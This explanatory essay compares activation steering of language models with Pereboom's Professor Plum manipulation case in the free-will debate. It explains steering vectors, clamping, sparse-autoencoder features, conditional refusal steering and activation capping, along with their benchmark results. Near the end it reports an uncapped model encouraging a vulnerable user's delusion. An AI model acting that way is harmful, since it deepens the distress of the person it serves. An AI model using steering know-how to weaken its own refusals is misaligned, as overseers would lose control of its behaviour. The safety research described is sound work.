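# Activation steering and moral responsibility: is a steered language model like a person whose brain is being manipulated?

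## What is the manipulation case, and what in a language model could be manipulated?

Activation steering is a way of changing what a language model does while it runs. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text, computes a very large number of intermediate values, and produces more text. Engineers can change some of those values partway through, without retraining the model or changing the user's instructions. This may change the tone or topic of the text, or which requests the model refuses.

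Moral responsibility, as philosophers of free will use the term, is the relation between a person and an act that makes it appropriate to blame or praise the person for the act. Since at least the 1960s, philosophers have asked how this responsibility is affected when somebody else interferes with the person's mind. In one much-discussed example, a team of neuroscientists alters a man's brain states, and he then reasons his way to committing a murder. Activation steering looks much like this, because somebody outside the model changes the internal states that produce its behaviour, and the rest of the processing carries on. If the man is not to blame for the murder, perhaps a steered model would not be to blame for what it does either. But a model may not be the kind of thing that can properly be blamed for anything, whether or not it is steered.

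### Professor Plum and the button

The murder example comes from the Cornell philosopher Derk Pereboom, who calls it Case 1 and has rewritten it several times since 1995. The 2014 version, from his book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, appears in full in his *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, a reply to two commentators on the book.

A team of neuroscientists can use radio-like technology to alter Professor Plum's neural states at any time. Plum is about to consider whether to kill Ms. White, whose death would benefit him personally. Just before he starts, the neuroscientists press a button that produces a brain state amounting to strongly egoistic reasoning. They know this reasoning will deterministically lead him to decide to kill her. Plum deliberates, decides to kill White, and does so. If they had not pressed the button, his reasoning would not have been egoistic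 enough, and he would not have killed her.

In some ways the intervention is small. Nobody plants the decision itself in Plum's head, and nobody gives him a desire he cannot resist. Plum is a fairly selfish man to begin with. He often reasons egoistically, sometimes strongly so, and moral reasons hold him back mainly when the selfish ones are weak. The button strengthens a tendency he already had, for one stretch of thinking. Pereboom settled on a single brief push because critics had doubted that a man under constant control would be acting at all. (A still later wording, which De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, quote, swaps the radio for "remote optogenetic neural stimulation", the control of nerve cells by light.)

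The example depends on Plum being otherwise in good order. Compatibilists, who hold that people can act freely and responsibly even if earlier causes determine everything they do, have proposed various conditions that would be enough for responsible action. Plum meets four of the best known, all at once. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, labels them by their defenders, and Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains how Plum meets each:

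- Plum acts from his own character and under no constraint, a condition that goes back to David Hume and A. J. Ayer. Selfish reasons generally weigh heavily with him, so killing for advantage is not out of character, and the desire he acts on is one he could have resisted.
- The desire that moves him matches his higher-order desires, that is, his desires about which of his desires should move him. This is Harry Frankfurt's condition. Plum wants to kill White, and he also wants that desire to be the one he acts on.
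- His deliberation is reasons-responsive, as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require: given good enough reasons, it would have come out differently. If Plum had expected worse consequences for himself, he would have let White live.
- He has what Jay Wallace calls reflective self-control. Plum can grasp moral reasons, apply them and regulate his conduct by them, and he typically does so when little self-interest is at stake.

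Fischer worried that readers would still picture Plum in the grip of something irresistible. Pereboom answered by putting numbers on the case. He supposes that egoism in reasoning comes in "egoistic strength units". The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units is the least that will guarantee the decision in these exact circumstances, and they induce exactly 15 because units are expensive. If Plum had just heard of a bigger pay rise than he expected, it would have taken 16 units, and with 15 he would not have killed White. So Plum's thinking still varies with his circumstances during the manipulation. The pay rise arguably gives him a reason not to kill White, since he now has less to gain from the murder. Pereboom's other example, in which a good journal has just accepted Plum's paper, looks more like a change of mood.

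Pereboom also stipulates that the equipment cannot produce more than 15 units, so the neuroscientists cannot raise the dose any further. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias had pointed out that people may otherwise imagine them standing by to raise it if Plum turned out kinder than expected. Plum could then seem blameless because of this imagined backup rather than the actual push.

### What the example is for

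Case 1 begins an argument against compatibilism. De Marco and Cyr, who survey arguments of this kind, reduce many of them to two premises: the manipulated agent is not responsible for the act, and that agent does not differ in any way relevant to responsibility from an ordinary agent in a world where earlier causes determine every event. If both premises hold, ordinary agents in such a world are not responsible either, and compatibilism is false. Pereboom argues for this conclusion with four cases. In Case 2 the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life and then leave him alone. In Case 3 nobody programs him, but his community's training practices make him just as egoistic before he is old enough to do anything about it. In Case 4 he has a normal upbringing, and the past and the laws of nature determine his decision as they determine everything else. Plum's reasoning is the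 same in all four cases. Pereboom finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could make Plum responsible in one and not in the other. He thinks the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in any of them is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he decides. He denies that the involvement of other people in the early cases matters, since Plum would seem just as blameless if a machine that nobody designed had produced the same states in him.

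Some philosophers resist the argument with a hard-line reply, that Plum is responsible in Case 1. Others give a soft-line reply, agreeing that he is not responsible but attributing this to something that ordinary determined agents do not share. Pereboom admits that his own verdict on Case 1 is an intuition, and that a compatibilist who doesn't share it is not being irrational.

How this dispute is resolved determines what steering could excuse. On Pereboom's view, as Caruso's *Précis* describes it, nobody ever deserves blame in the sense at issue, including a steered model, an unsteered model and the engineer. On a hard-line reply, a model that met the compatibilist conditions would be to blame whether or not anyone had steered it. Steering itself could excuse the model only on a soft-line reply, and whether it does depends on which feature of manipulation excuses and whether steering has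 that feature.

### Responsible in which sense?

"Responsible" has several senses, and a steered model could be responsible in one sense but not in another. The least demanding is causal responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes from moral responsibility. A storm can be causally responsible for a power cut, and the button and Plum's decision are both among the causes of White's death. Language models are already causally responsible for many things, such as the loss of files when someone runs a faulty program that a model wrote.

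Attributability is more demanding. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own values or character. A cruel remark is attributable to the speaker if they make it out of spite, but not if they say the same words during a seizure.

In *Free Will*, Pereboom explains that an agent who is blameworthy in the basic desert sense deserves blame just for having done the act while sensitive to its being wrong. The blame doesn't have to do any good or be backed by rules that people would agree to. He illustrates this with a thought experiment derived from Kant. A man has viciously murdered everyone else on an isolated island and is too full of hatred ever to reform. Punishing him would not protect or teach anyone, and there is no society left whose rules it might uphold. Many people still think that he deserves severe punishment. If they are right, he deserves it in the basic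 sense, because the example rules out everything else that could justify it.

Compatibilists and their opponents disagree about basic desert. Almost everyone on either side accepts that, even if determinism is true, it can make sense to ask a wrongdoer "Why did you decide to do that?" in the hope of changing the person's behaviour. Caruso's *Précis* describes the form of blame Pereboom favours, which aims to protect potential victims, repair relationships and improve character, without appealing to desert.

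Basic desert is the main question for steered models, too. We can tell that a steered output caused some harm, or that somebody should fix the system that produced it, without a theory of free will. It is much less obvious whether the model itself would deserve blame. Attributability bears on this question because an act that did not express the model at all would be a poor ground for blaming the model.

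### What there is to manipulate

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, often several dozen, that each do further computation. An activation is the list of numbers the model has computed for a given token at a given layer, which later layers use as input. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total for that token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

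An outsider who wants to change a model's behaviour can intervene in three places. The first is the text, where a user can add an instruction, an argument or a lie. The second is the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. Developers change those by training the model further. Steering changes the third, the activations, which exist only during a particular run. Because the layers add to a shared total, the stream, a change to it at one layer remains available to every later layer, and those layers process the change as they would anything else in the stream.

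Steering resembles the manipulation of Plum mainly in that last fact. The neuroscientists change a temporary state that his own reasoning then works from, without arguing with him or rebuilding him.

### Could a model be responsible for anything?

Pereboom begins with a man whom nearly everyone would hold responsible on an ordinary day, so pressing the button seems to take his responsibility away. If the neuroscientists had aimed their device at a sleepwalker, there would have been no responsibility to take away. A language model may always be in the sleepwalker's position. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, report that most philosophers who write about the question think present-day robots and AI agents fail the conditions for moral agency, though they don't agree on exactly what those conditions are. That judgment was about the systems of 2019,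 which could do far less than those of 2026. If it also holds for current models, steering cannot remove their responsibility, because they have none.

Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, is more open to the possibility, at least for free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes that a system has free will if it meets three conditions, whatever it is made of. It must be an intentional agent, meaning it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have more than one course of action open to it. It must also have causal control, meaning its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. The system would not have acted without the intention, and would have acted again given the same intention in similar circumstances.

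List judges whether a system can hold beliefs, pursue goals and make choices by how well explanations in those terms work. He takes this idea from Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well. List's version depends less on the observer, because he treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the system really has these capacities. He says that thermostats and chess computers don't qualify, because a purely mechanical account explains them at least as well. When a system is so complex that no mechanical account is practically feasible, talk of choices and goals may be indispensable, as it is with people.

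List also doesn't think it matters that a computer's lowest-level operations are deterministic. Many different low-level states fit the same description of a system's beliefs and goals, and those states may lead to different actions. So more than one action can be possible at the level of beliefs and goals, where talk of choice belongs, even if the exact hardware state allows only one.

One standard objection to applying this to a language model is that the model gives inconsistent answers to different users and so has no stable beliefs for an explanation to cite. List replies that belief-like internal states may help a model predict text, and he cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found representations of space and time inside language models that held steady when the prompts varied. This is decent evidence for something like beliefs but weaker evidence for goals, and List does not claim that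 any current system passes his test.

List also separates free will from fitness for moral responsibility. He defines free will descriptively, and thinks great apes plausibly have it. Moral responsibility requires a richer kind of agency that includes moral cognition, which non-human animals largely lack, so free will is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. He treats consciousness as a separate question and holds that free will does not require it.

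Plum seems to pass the checklist even with the button pressed, a complication List does not discuss. Plum acts on his beliefs and desires, he could have decided otherwise at the psychological level, and his decision makes the difference to whether White dies. If he is nonetheless blameless, the checklist must leave out the reason, which presumably has something to do with where his state of mind came from.

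### The objection from engineered history

Some philosophers think the origin of a machine's states of mind counts against holding it responsible. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä note that sceptics about robot responsibility usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion or self-reflection, and that roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore suppose that robots have every capacity that moral agency requires, and argue that they would still not be responsible because of how they got those capacities.

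The argument rests on a case from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of careful reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann. After failing to persuade her, he hires brainwashers who secretly erase her competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does, and she enjoys her new life and, on reflection, endorses it as fully as Ann endorses hers. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous but Beth is not. Since the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, the difference must lie in their histories. What happened to Beth is often called bypassing, because the brainwashers changed her attitudes without engaging her own capacity to assess them.

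Mele adds that a value is not authentically a person's own if they cannot get rid of it and did not arrange this themselves. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, a reward function sets that objective by scoring outcomes, and the system learns by trial and error to maximise its score. Engineers choose the reward function, and the robot cannot get rid of it. Whatever the robot later learns, its actions stem from an attitude that others forced on it, which undermines its responsibility for them.

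One could object that genes and upbringing program people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only a particular kind of outside determination undermines autonomy, and that engineering is of that kind. But they also accept Mele's view that the source of a compelled attitude need not be an agent, which makes the distinction hard to maintain. People cannot get rid of hunger or the fear of pain, and did not arrange to have them. Either these drives undermine human responsibility too, or people can be responsible despite having some attitudes that came from outside and that they cannot get rid of. In the second case, it would take further argument to show that a robot's attitudes do undermine its responsibility.

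The comparison with language models is also loose. A reward function shapes a model's parameters during training, but the model does not normally use it when answering a user. Training leaves the model with a set of dispositions, which may well count as unsheddable because the model cannot rewrite its parameters during a conversation. It is far from clear whether these dispositions amount to one engineered master desire, as in the robot that Hakli and Mäkelä describe.

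The example of Beth fits steering better than it fits engineering. Beth had values and a capacity to assess new ones, which the brainwashers bypassed. A model before training has neither, so there is nothing to bypass. Hakli and Mäkelä know this, and they rely instead on a more exotic case of Mele's, in which a devil creates an agent who already has unsheddable attitudes. People's reactions to that devil are likely to be less firm than their reactions to the dean. A trained model that is then steered is at least a candidate for Beth's position, because it already has settled dispositions for the steering to override.

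Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing machines with companies. People hold companies responsible without supposing that they are conscious, so a lack of consciousness should not by itself excuse machines. He argues that machines are excused because they lack control, and he illustrates this with two cases. In the first, X secretly limits Y's options so that everything Y can do will make Z suffer. Y may still be responsible, since he may genuinely want to do what he does. In the second, X tampers with Y's beliefs and desires so that Y can only form intentions to harm Z. Y then does what he wants, but he is not responsible, because X has determined what he wants. Courtenage thinks that designing a machine resembles the tampering, because designers specify what the machine will seek and how it will choose.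 Companies have designers too, but the objection does not apply to them because their human members bring their own free agency.

Courtenage allows one exception: if a design were abstract and high-level enough, its influence might fall below some threshold, leaving the machine enough freedom to be responsible. He doesn't say how to measure that influence or how weak it must be, and it is not obvious on which side of the threshold a language model falls. Learning to predict the next token in a huge body of human writing is about as abstract as an objective gets, and nobody specifies the attitudes that result. But developers then usually train the model further towards a character they have described in some detail.

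### The question in conditional form

If the objection from engineered history succeeds, it applies equally to the steered and the unsteered model, since both have the same designers, and steering a model again makes no difference to its responsibility. The comparison with Plum is worth making only if we suppose that some model meets the conditions for responsibility when nobody is steering it, and that being a product of training does not disqualify it. The question is then whether steering that model would take away responsibility it would otherwise have had.

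A trained model has reasonably stable tendencies that could pass for a character, and it often changes what it does when a user gives it a good reason, which at least looks like reasons-responsiveness. Wallace's self-control requires more, because the model would have to grasp moral reasons and govern its conduct by them, and a sceptic will see only a talent for producing the right words. Frankfurt's condition is harder still to meet, because it requires desires about desires, and a model's statement that it wants to want something is weak evidence that it has such desires.

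Basic desert may also require a capacity to suffer. In *Free Will*, Pereboom writes that a wrongdoer deserves blame or punishment "in a way she would experience as painful or harmful", a clause that does not appear in the definition in his 2014 book. If basic desert includes that clause, a model that experiences nothing could not deserve blame in the basic sense, however well it reasoned, and the supposition would have to include a capacity to suffer. An understanding of right and wrong might be enough under the 2014 definition.

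## How is a language model steered while it runs?

Whether steering could excuse a model depends partly on how it changes the model's computation. In the basic method, an engineer adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activation at some layer, and the next layer takes the sum as its input. The hard part is finding a vector that reliably corresponds to something people would recognise, such as a topic, a tone or an emotion.

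### Making a steering vector

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Models tend to represent a concept as a direction in this space, so the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Steering relies on this pattern, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis is an approximation and fits some concepts better than others.

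The simplest way to find a direction is to compare the model's activations on two prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) describes one such method, Activation Addition. The researchers run the model on a pair such as "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", record the activations at one layer, and subtract one set from the other. They multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add the result to the activations when the model reads a new prompt. Given the opening "I went up to my friend and said", the unsteered model continued with an apology for not being able to help. With the wedding vector, it began discussing an episode of *Wedding Season*. In GPT-2-XL, an old and small OpenAI model, steering at the best layer turned the output to weddings over 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without steering.

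Any two prompts also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. Most later methods therefore average over many examples:

v = (average activation on examples with the concept) − (average activation on examples without it)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, used 72 examples of each kind per concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions to get 500 differences to average.

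Suppose a toy model's activations have only three entries, and the average activation is (0.3, 1.2, −0.4) on prompts about weddings and (0.3, 0.2, −0.4) on similar prompts about other things. Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (0, 1, 0). The toy model represents weddings entirely in its second entry. In a real model, the direction would be spread over many entries, but the calculation is the same.

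How well a steering vector works depends a good deal on which activations it is made from. To get a vector for emoji-heavy writing, one can average activations over answers full of emoji, or read the activation at the last token of a prompt that asks for such an answer, before any emoji has appeared. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods across three models and several kinds of target. Vectors from the end of the prompt succeeded 48% of the time, and vectors averaged over finished answers succeeded 20% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that good steering vectors capture what the model is about to do more than what the text already contains. If so, the better vectors act on something like a readiness to behave in a certain way, which makes them more interesting for a comparison with Plum than a vector that merely made a word more likely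 to appear.

### Adding, removing and clamping

Let the toy model's activation for some token be h = (1.0, 0.2, −0.5). To steer it, the engineer computes

h' = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. With α = 2 the result is (1.0, 2.2, −0.5). The second entry has gone up by 2 and the others haven't moved. A negative α would push the activation away from weddings.

An engineer can also remove the direction by measuring how far h extends along v and subtracting that much of v from h. Because v has length 1, this measurement is the dot product h·v, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Here it is 0.2. Removal leaves (1.0, 0, −0.5), so the later layers receive no information about weddings from this token at this point in the computation.

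Clamping sets the amount along the direction to a fixed value, whatever it was before. Clamping the amount from 0.2 to 5 gives h + (5 − 0.2)v = (1.0, 5, −0.5).

Comparing adding with clamping takes a second token, because with only one, both seem to just produce a bigger number. Suppose the second token comes from a sentence that already mentions a bride, and the token's activation is (1.0, 3.0, −0.5).

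| Operation | Token with 0.2 along v | Token with 3.0 along v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.0, 0.2, −0.5) | (1.0, 3.0, −0.5) |
| Add with α = 2 | (1.0, 2.2, −0.5) | (1.0, 5.0, −0.5) |
| Remove the direction | (1.0, 0, −0.5) | (1.0, 0, −0.5) |
| Clamp to 5 | (1.0, 5, −0.5) | (1.0, 5, −0.5) |

Addition keeps the gap of 2.8 between the two tokens, so later layers still receive information about which one was about a wedding. Removal and clamping both erase the gap, so this direction no longer carries any information about the text at that layer, although other directions may. Whether a steered model still responds to what it reads may therefore depend on which operation the engineer used.

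Steering strengths are hard to compare across experiments because doubling the length of v has the same effect as doubling α, and different methods produce vectors of very different lengths. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared averaged differences with vectors taken from a trained classifier. On two of its three models, the classifier's vectors needed a strength about 20 times larger for a similar effect. To judge whether a strength of 3 is weak or strong, one needs to know the length of the vector and the usual size of the activations.

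### Sparse autoencoders and Golden Gate Claude

Averaging over examples requires the engineer to know in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that searches a model's activations for recurring directions without a list of concepts to start from. It has two parts. The encoder reads an activation x and computes a value for each of a large number of features:

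fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those values, where each feature has its own direction dᵢ:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training penalises the autoencoder for errors in the rebuilt activation and for the total amount of feature activity. The second penalty makes the autoencoder sparse, because the total penalty is lowest when nearly all features are at zero on any given token. After training, researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

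In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. They found features for people, cities and kinds of programming mistake. Many of these features responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures. The decomposition was far from complete. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

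Feature clamping holds one of these features at a chosen value, just as the toy example held the wedding direction at 5. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the same paper, reports that the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers clamped the feature for the bridge to ten times the highest value they had observed. In the toy model, prompts about weddings averaged 1.2 along the wedding direction, so a comparable clamp would be 12 or more, a state that no ordinary text would put the model in.

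Another feature was active on errors in computer code. The researchers gave the model a correct program for adding two numbers and clamped this feature to three times its maximum, and the model produced an error message for an error that wasn't there. They then gave it a program with a misspelled variable and clamped the feature to a large negative value, and the model gave the answer that a correct program would have given. When they added a marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the program without the misspelling. The bridge clamp had mostly changed the subject of the output. With the error feature clamped high, the later layers seem to have processed a correct program as though it were faulty but otherwise worked normally, which is more like giving a person a false belief than an obsession.

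In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to the bridge version for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and if a user asked for a love story, it would write one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to pretend to be a bridge nor trained it on extra text about bridges. The demonstration is still the best-known case of steering, but it is unusual because the clamp was extremely strong and applied to every conversation.

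### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector that pushes a model towards some behaviour does so on every input, even where that behaviour is unwanted. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), adding a vector that makes a model decline requests caused a small model to decline to name two countries that use the euro.

Their solution uses two vectors. One is an ordinary steering vector v. The other, the condition vector c, comes from contrasting prompts too, but it marks a kind of input, such as questions about health. The system measures how closely the current activation lines up with c and adds v only if the result passes a threshold θ:

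h' = h + g·αv, where g = 1 if the similarity passes θ, and g = 0 otherwise

In the toy model, let c = (1, 0, 0) and the threshold θ = 0.8. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between h and the part of h that lies along c. For h = (1.0, 0.2, −0.5) it is about 0.88, so the gate opens and h becomes (1.0, 2.2, −0.5) as before. For a token with the activation (0.2, 0.2, −0.5), it is only about 0.35, so the gate stays shut and the activation doesn't change. In practice, Lee and colleagues add another mathematical adjustment, and depending on the layer they may open the gate when the similarity is below the threshold instead of above it. Once something in the text has opened the gate, the system keeps adding v for the rest of the output.

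Lee and colleagues tested conditional steering on seven models, using 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones that had not been used to make the vectors. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, it raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Reversing the comparison applies the vector to everything except the chosen kind of input, which is one way to build an assistant that only answers questions about health.

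The condition can also determine the direction of the push. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) concerns the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. The researchers estimated from a model's activations whether it was processing a valid or an invalid argument, and made α negative in one case and positive in the other. On one small Llama model, accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points. *GAPS* (2026) uses a separate gate for each entry of the activation. It pushes an entry only if that entry helps to distinguish the wanted concept from the unwanted one, and only while the entry's current value looks more typical of the unwanted one.

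Unlike the basic method, a conditional system steers the model only when the model's own activations meet a condition. How the model processes a prompt therefore partly determines whether it is steered at all. An outsider still chose the condition, the threshold and the vector.

### Keeping an activation within a range

Activation capping also leaves most activations unchanged, but it works by limiting the value along one direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues introduced it in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They had three openly available models answer the same questions while playing 275 different roles, from reviewer to ghost, and again while behaving normally. They subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high value along it means the model is close to its usual character as a helpful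 assistant. The value falls in some conversations, particularly those in which a user is emotionally vulnerable or presses the model to reflect on its own nature. It tends to stay high when users ask for practical instructions or help with code.

Capping sets a minimum, τ, for the value along the axis:

h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If h·v is already above τ, the term on the right is zero and the activation doesn't change. If h·v is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. This makes τ a minimum, so the name "cap" is slightly misleading. Suppose v in the toy model is the Assistant Axis and τ is 0.5. The activation (1.0, 0.2, −0.5) would become (1.0, 0.5, −0.5), a push of 0.3, while (1.0, 3.0, −0.5) would stay the same.

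Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once, eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a character in order to get harmful answers, and it did not lower performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. They also replayed some long conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user had become convinced that they had discovered a new kind of mind inside Qwen, and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model encouraged the user, but with capping it answered the same messages more cautiously and stopped reinforcing the delusion.

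Lu and colleagues set the floor, τ, at the 25th percentile of the values in their sample, which mixed role-play with normal behaviour. They report that the average normal response lies roughly there, so many ordinary responses must fall a little below the floor and receive a small push. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not carry over to other languages. If the model's normal state in another language lies below the English floor, capping shifts the model even when nothing has gone wrong.

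### When steering is the same as editing the model

In the simplest kind of steering, changing a model's activations is equivalent to changing its parameters.

Many of the calculations inside a language model have the form Wx + b. Here x is the input to the calculation, W is a table of learned numbers that multiplies it, and b is a fixed list of learned numbers, called a bias, that the model adds every time. W and b are both parameters. Now suppose that an engineer steers by adding αv to the result. Then

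Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

The right-hand side describes an unsteered model whose bias is b + αv instead of b. In the toy model, let Wx = (0.7, 0.1, −0.9) and b = (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), which add up to (1.0, 0.2, −0.5) as before. Steering with α = 2 gives (1.0, 2.2, −0.5). Changing the bias to (0.3, 2.1, 0.4) without steering gives the same result. In a transformer, the layer adds this result to the residual stream, but the total is still the same on both sides. If the model has no bias at that point, as in some designs, the engineer can add one and set it to αv.

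This is why researchers often describe steering in terms of biases. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* compares its vectors to "virtual bias terms". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) defines the method as adding a learned bias to the activations.

The equivalence is exact, apart from rounding, only if three conditions hold. The vector and its strength must be the same for every input. The engineer has to add the vector at every token, including those in the user's prompt, because a bias acts on all of them. The new bias also has to enter the computation at the same place as the vector. For example, if the model rescales a layer's output before adding it to the stream, a bias placed before the rescaling won't have the same effect as a vector added after it.

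In practice, steering often breaks one of these conditions. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* adds its vectors at only some token positions. Ye and colleagues add theirs while the model generates text but not while it processes the prompt. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (Wang and Koehn, 2026) intervenes only at the last token before the answer.

Conditional steering is not equivalent to editing a bias, because the edited bias would have to equal b for inputs that leave the gate shut and b + αv for inputs that open it. No fixed bias can equal both unless αv is zero, in which case there is no steering. Clamping and capping aren't equivalent either, because the size of the push depends on the activation. For example, clamping to 5 added 4.8 to one of the toy tokens and 2.0 to the other. One could build the gate or the clamp into the network as an extra component,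 and the whole would then be a fixed program like any other, but this would change the network's design rather than only its bias.

Pereboom's neuroscientists alter Plum's brain just before he deliberates in Case 1 and program him at the start of his life in Case 2. Similarly, one engineer might add a constant vector throughout a conversation, while another makes the equivalent change to the model's bias before the conversation begins. The two models would assign the same probability to every possible next token in response to every possible prompt, so their behavior couldn't show which method had been used. If only one of them is responsible for what it does, the difference has to lie in something other than how they process the conversation, such as their history or the engineer's continuing ability to change the vector.

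### How well steering works

Wu and colleagues built *AxBench* because earlier tests of steering had been small and hard to compare. They took 500 concepts for each of four test settings and tried to make two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, work each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a steered model that talks only about bridges scores zero if it ignores the question.

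Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every steering method tested. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, came next. In a later compilation of results by Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, prompting scores 1.075 on the 9B model, averaged differences 0.322 and clamped autoencoder features 0.191. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this. They found that autoencoder features do nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, if researchers use labelled examples to choose and label the features. But LoRA scored below prompting, so even by their account autoencoder features rank below prompting too.

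Jin and colleagues then outperformed prompting without using a fixed vector. They trained an extra network that takes the model's current activation and a written description of the concept, and outputs a direction in which to move the activation. The method takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the direction from the new activation, and repeats, for three steps in total. The path from the old activation to the new one can therefore curve, and it differs from token to token. If the network always output the same direction, the method would reduce to h + αv. On concepts that had not appeared in its training, the method scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model, against 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. The improvement is large on the smaller model and very slight on the larger one, and both scores are well short of the maximum of 2. An answer that earned one point out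 of two on every criterion would score 1.

Steering has practical uses where prompting is not the obvious alternative. Wang and Koehn used autoencoder features associated with particular languages to help Gemma 3 12B answer questions in those languages. Average accuracy on a test of everyday causal reasoning rose from 54.5% to 65.8% across nine languages, but Italian improved by 17.5 points and Estonian by only 1.5. On another test, of whether one sentence follows from another, the German score fell by 2.5 points.

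Steering results are typically uneven. Fan and colleagues produced 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and a wide range of strengths. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer expressed the concept and still made sense as a reply. Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. Those figures include many strengths that were bound to fail, so they understate what a careful engineer could achieve. Success is most common at intermediate strengths, because the concept doesn't show up at low strengths and the answer becomes incoherent at high ones, for instance an unbroken row of emoji. The best range differs a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength takes the output from unaffected to incoherent. Formatting habits such as writing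 in capitals were harder to produce than asking the user a clarifying question or taking on a persona.

Even a vector that works on average can do nothing for a particular input, or push the output the wrong way. Braun studied 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model and found that steering was more reliable when the differences that went into the average pointed in similar directions. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction is too simple to capture many behaviours. Robertson and colleagues think a good direction often exists, but that engineers miss it because the right layer and strength vary by concept. They needed about 40% fewer trials to get close to the best result when they used the agreement between the differences to decide which layers to try first. The two explanations are compatible, and Robertson and colleagues' data partly support Braun's, because even the best result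 they found tended to be worse for concepts whose direction changed from one question to the next.

The usable range of strengths may shrink as models grow. The online essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports a small experiment on several sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. The experimenter asked each model what type of bird a caracara is (it is a kind of falcon) while adding a vector made by subtracting "hawk" from "owl", and used five simple programming questions to check how much the vector damaged the model. At some strengths the smaller models answered "owl" and could still program, but the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more factual questions, asked only of the three smaller models, showed the same narrowing.

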